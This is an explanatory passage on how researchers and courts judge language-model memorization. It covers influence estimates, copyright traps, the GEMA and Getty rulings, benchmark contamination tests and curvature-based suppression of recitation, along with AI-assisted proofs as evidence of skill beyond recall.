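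When the output recombines training data, a search of that data returns many short matches, which are weak evidence of the output's sources. Even in human writing from outside the Infini-gram collection, the longest match ending at a given token was typically seven tokens long. Any fluent paragraph will therefore match a large corpus in dozens of places, whether a person or a model wrote it. A search for exact words also misses sources that the model paraphrased.

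### Estimating influence

Influence estimates ask a different question, which is how the output would have changed if a particular example had not been in the training data. For an output y, an example z and a training set D,

influence of z on y = log P(y | model trained on D) − log P(y | model trained on D without z)

Computing this exactly means training the model again for every example. Some researchers train a limited number of models on random subsets and compare those that saw the example with those that didn't. Others use influence functions, an approximation from statistics that needs only the finished model. Up to a constant,

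influence of z on y ≈ ∇log P(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

Each gradient ∇ lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the text. The score is high when the changes that make z more probable also make y more probable. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, corrects for how sensitive the loss is in each direction. For a language model, H is too large to store, so researchers approximate it. A team at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters, and found that the influence on typical outputs was spread over many training sequences.

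The experiment by Banaei and colleagues suggests why. Training on an arXiv paper raised its log-probability by 0.023 nats per token more than that of its partner. But the partners, which the model never saw, rose by 0.042, because the team had inserted thousands of other arXiv papers. By these figures, nearly two thirds of an inserted paper's gain would have happened without it. (The researchers can't rule out a small contribution from differences in hardware.)

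When a model copies a passage, an influence estimate can provide evidence that a particular document affected the output, which a search can't do. The estimate is less useful when the output recombines sources, because it will usually be a long list of small contributions in an unreliable order. Approximate influence methods also estimate the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in the finished model, which may differ from the effect of removing the example and retraining.

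It is much easier to attribute a model's abilities to a collection of documents than to a single document. With their near-perfect reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on the inserted set. They needed 14 with a reference trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with an earlier, publicly downloadable version of the model. A publisher with a large archive could therefore in principle show that a developer had used it, but the writer of one article could not. The publisher would need comparable articles that the model had certainly not seen, because otherwise a general shift towards the publisher's subject matter would look like evidence.

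Publishers can also create that evidence in advance. A copyright trap is a made-up sentence that the owner inserts repeatedly in a text before publishing it. The owner can generate any number of similar sentences and leave them unpublished as controls for a matched comparison. Shilov and colleagues proposed varying the wording of each trap so that deduplication wouldn't remove it.

### Are memorized texts copies?

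Copyright disputes depend partly on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it memorized. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results on this question within a week of each other.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which users could obtain from ChatGPT with simple prompts. The Munich court held that both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in its answers were reproductions, and that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover them. An appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues wrote about the ruling in January 2026.

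In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the UK. The High Court in London accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the model was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

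The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court considered a model that reproduced the lyrics when prompted, while the London court considered weights that, it found, had never contained the works. Both rulings are consistent with the evidence on capacity, which indicates that a model can store some of its training works but not most of them.

The argument for treating memorized text as a copy is that a model can reproduce it. United States law defines a copy as a material object from which a work can be perceived or reproduced, including with the aid of a machine. Ahmed and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that weights holding a memorized work can meet this definition, and others who reach a similar conclusion for European law. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) states that current language models and image generators clearly do memorize part of their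 training data.

The opposing view is that a model holds statistics and uses them to generate text. A footnote in Google's *VaultGemma* says that a model memorizes attributes of its training data which, in certain cases, let it generate that data, but denies that the model "contains" the data in the sense of holding a copy. *The AI Filing Cabinet That Isn't There*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes the argument about personal data and warns that policy that treats models as searchable stores of records would distort both innovation and privacy enforcement.

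This second view is right about the corpus as a whole, because at the measured capacity a model could hold roughly a thousandth of a modern training set. It is much weaker for a work that the model can reproduce. When a short prompt makes Llama 3.1 70B produce an entire novel nearly word for word, the information must come from the weights, because the prompt contains almost none of it. The weights are unreadable, but so is a compressed file, and few people would say that the file doesn't contain the document. The better objection to this comparison is that a zip file returns its contents every time, whereas a model returns a memorized passage with some probability, which can be 99% or one in a billion billion. Researchers can measure that probability, but how high it must be for a stored passage to count as a copy is a legal choice.

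In *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, both decided in June 2025, American judges found that training could be fair use, with limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that both judges also said the writers suing had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Later extraction results could supply such evidence for some works, but Cooper, whom prospective plaintiffs have approached about the dispute over five-word matches, warns against treating separate claims as one. A model may have memorized a book that nobody can extract in practice, and even when someone can extract passages, readers may not accept them in place of the book. Whether copies replace sales of the original is a separate question that depends partly on the cost of obtaining the text. The combined suits by writers and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026,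 according to the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors.

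## What follows for claims about capability

Courts ask whether a model holds a copy of a book. People who rely on test scores face a similar question, which is whether a model that passes an exam had a copy of the answers. They often take a high score as proof of skill or dismiss it as recall, but the score alone supports neither conclusion. Anyone who credits skill has to show that the model would do about as well on comparable questions it has never seen. Anyone who blames recall has to show that the questions were in the training data and also that the model would have scored lower without them. The quantity in dispute is

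inflation = the model's score − the score of the same model trained without the test questions

Researchers can measure score inflation directly only when they control the training. In their *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues trained two matching models and added test questions to the training data of only one. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) calculate from the published *Hubble* results that one copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21, and 256 copies by about 40.

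Leaked questions don't always raise scores. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared the same late stage of training with and without the benchmark material found in its data. Scores on some tests changed substantially, but on one set of programming problems the model scored close to zero either way. The cleaned data also lacked more than 60,000 ordinary practice questions for one reading test, so some of the lost points may reflect less practice.

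### Novel wording

One way to look for evidence that a model does more than recall its training data is to check whether its output is new. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of measures for this, called RAVEN, in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* They counted the share of n-grams (runs of n words) in generated text that do not occur in the training text, then compared it with the same share for human writing the models had not seen. They tested GPT-2 and three smaller models trained on Wikipedia. The models' short n-grams were novel less often than those in the human writing, and their longer ones were novel at least as often. Even so, the models sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

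Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found the reverse for Pythia models. Runs of more than four tokens were less often novel in the models' text than in human writing, and shorter runs were more often novel. Larger models and decoding methods that favour probable tokens produced less novel text. The two studies used different models, training texts and human baselines, so their conflicting results may be weak evidence about language models in general.

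A high novelty score can rule out long copies, but it is not evidence of skill. It is also easy to get, even for a model with one word of context. In at least three quarters of the sequences from the order-1 model of *Eugene Onegin*, every four-word run was new. Correct answers, meanwhile, often repeat words from the training data, because there are few ways to write an answer such as "260".

### Searching the training data for test questions

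The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to search the training text for them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched several large text collections for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occurred in the collection. In a 17-terabyte web collection, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were dirty. For 82.6% of all dirty entries, the collection also contained the answer in the benchmark's own format.

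The reading test SQuAD had the highest rate, 40.1%, but for reading tests the team searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so finding them on the web doesn't mean the questions leaked.

An exact search also misses reworded questions. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model family, removed training documents that shared runs of eight tokens with benchmark questions, but note that this misses paraphrases and translations. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased questions raise scores too. Finding no test questions in one collection also doesn't show that models trained on other data haven't seen them. Xu and colleagues found no dirty questions from the programming test HumanEval in the 17-terabyte collection, but at least one model has memorized nearly all of the test's questions.

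That result comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which tests models instead of their data. The researchers gave four base models (models without chatbot training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of HumanEval and reproduced the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9.1%.

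To adjust for leaks, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four. But a model may be able to solve a question it can also recite, so this adjustment probably lowers scores too much. The last two columns below, calculated from the published figures, separate the questions that ERNIE wrote out from the rest.

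| Benchmark | Share written out | Original score | Score with leaks marked wrong | Accuracy on questions written out | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% (6 problems) |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it didn't recite. It may be good at these tests, or it may have memorized those questions too without reciting them in this experiment. The recitation proves that the questions it recited were in the training data, but not how much, if at all, this inflated its score.

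The test can also give false alarms. For all four models, it flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked, but WinoGrande's questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one question by editing the other. A comparison with unseen questions of the same type would identify these false alarms, as it does for other verbatim matches.

### Altering known questions

A model that has only memorized an answer should fail when someone changes the question so that the answer changes too. But good variants are hard to write. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier automatic methods supplied the correct answer for only 80 to 87% of the problems they rewrote from MATH, a set of competition-style problems, so even a perfect solver would appear to lose 13 to 20 points.

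Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten problem only if a program could prove its answer in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy fell by 21.1 points on the easiest problems, and many other small models also lost accuracy, but some models improved. The losses had almost no correlation with how much the wording or the numbers had changed. If the models had relied on remembering the original text, larger changes should have caused larger losses. The test leaves out about 40% of MATH because the method produced no proved variant of those problems.

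Larger models also lose points on altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two on 89 programming tasks in original and modified form. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. But models can lose a similar amount for reasons other than recall. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that adding a red herring to graduate economics problems cut accuracy by about 12 points, although the problems were otherwise unchanged and had the same answers. A drop on altered questions shows that a skill is fragile, which matters to users, but it doesn't show that the model had memorized the originals.

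### Questions newer than the model

Questions written after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data, so many evaluators compare scores on questions from before and after that date. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can falsely suggest that answers leaked into the training data. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that nobody could have answered with certainty until at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model's knowledge is greatest for the months just before its cutoff and gradually goes out of date, which produces the same pattern as leaked answers.

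Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is clean either. For a question from before the cutoff, researchers observe only

observed error = honest error − leakage

and any amount of leakage fits the data if the honest error is large enough. More questions don't help, because they only make the left side more precise.

Simple comparisons give mixed results. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set, but changes in medical knowledge could also contribute to the drop. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on newer material, though one recent model had only three newer questions.

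Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in accuracy at a model's training cutoff, since knowledge goes out of date gradually but memorization stops at once. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, they found a jump of 9.0 points at GPT-4o's cutoff and 9.5 points at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested. On forecasting questions, a comparison across developers found no jump for four newer models, although a closer comparison within one model family found a jump for GPT-5.5. The method can miss small effects, and it measures leakage only near the cutoff.

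A model can score better on a forecasting question even if it has only partly memorized the outcome. Suppose it would give an event a 40% chance without having seen any news of the outcome, and the event happened. Its squared error is 0.36. If a faint trace of the news in its training data raises the forecast to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, a reduction three quarters as large as it would get from knowing the outcome. A test that looks only for recited text would miss this.

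### Removing recitation from the weights

Another approach is to suppress a model's recall and see which abilities remain. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2025) introduces a way to do this using curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights change in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for directions that many texts use and low for directions that matter to only a few, such as those involved in reciting one passage.

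The team ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B and used the activity entering its feed-forward weights and the gradients coming back to estimate the curvature of each direction. In three of the 32 layers, they kept only the most curved directions, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The share of a set of memorized passages that the model could complete exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On memorized historical quotations, which the team had not used to tune the method, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

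| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The model therefore doesn't depend on its stored passages for logic puzzles or reading. Its recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed after the edit, but its recall of rare ones, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78%. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

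The results do not show that the model had memorized its arithmetic. Small transformers can learn a general method for division, and a precise method that only arithmetic uses would also have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why the edit hurt some tasks more than others. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* calls the method potentially heavy-handed.

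### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot repeat a proof from its training data if nobody has written that proof. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that, for yes-or-no questions, an ordinary computer can match a quantum one on most inputs without reading exponentially more of each one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company's research system, built on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it.

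Later that month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the set of links that connects a network with the lowest total weight. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. According to another of Aaronson's posts, they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own work as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

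Unlike the new sentences of a low-order counting model, these results are both new and correct. A random rearrangement of known mathematics would almost never pass a proof checker. Memory may still play a large role, because a proof can combine known techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians do, and a model has to have learned those techniques somewhere. The results also show what a system can do with days of computation and a way to check its work, which may be much more than a model can do in one attempt.

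Performance on everyday research is less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models often reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. These results are compatible with the proofs, since reusing an idea is different from reciting a passage, and no proof checker rejects a weak first attempt at a research report. Famous solved problems are also selected for success, whereas Epoch reported results on every task it set.

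### What capacity arguments can show

A model with 8 billion parameters can store only about 0.1% of a modern training corpus, but that is more than enough room for a benchmark. A thousand questions of 200 tokens each, at 2 bits per token, take up 400,000 bits, or about 0.0014% of the model's capacity. The limit on total storage doesn't determine which texts a model stores, and ERNIE's recitation of HumanEval shows that a benchmark can be among them.

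Random checks of the training data are also unlikely to settle the matter, because memorization is so uneven. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* describes a fine-tuning experiment with 9,723 medical questions. If ten of those were the most heavily memorized, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 90% of the time. Evaluators therefore have to test the benchmark they care about directly.

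Capacity arguments work better for sets of questions that are too large to store. There are about 400 billion different pairs of six-digit numbers, and storing their products would take about 16 trillion bits, more than 500 times the model's capacity. If the model multiplies most pairs in a random sample correctly without a calculator, it can't be looking up the answers. It may have memorized the products of single digits, as people do, but it must also have learned a way to combine them.
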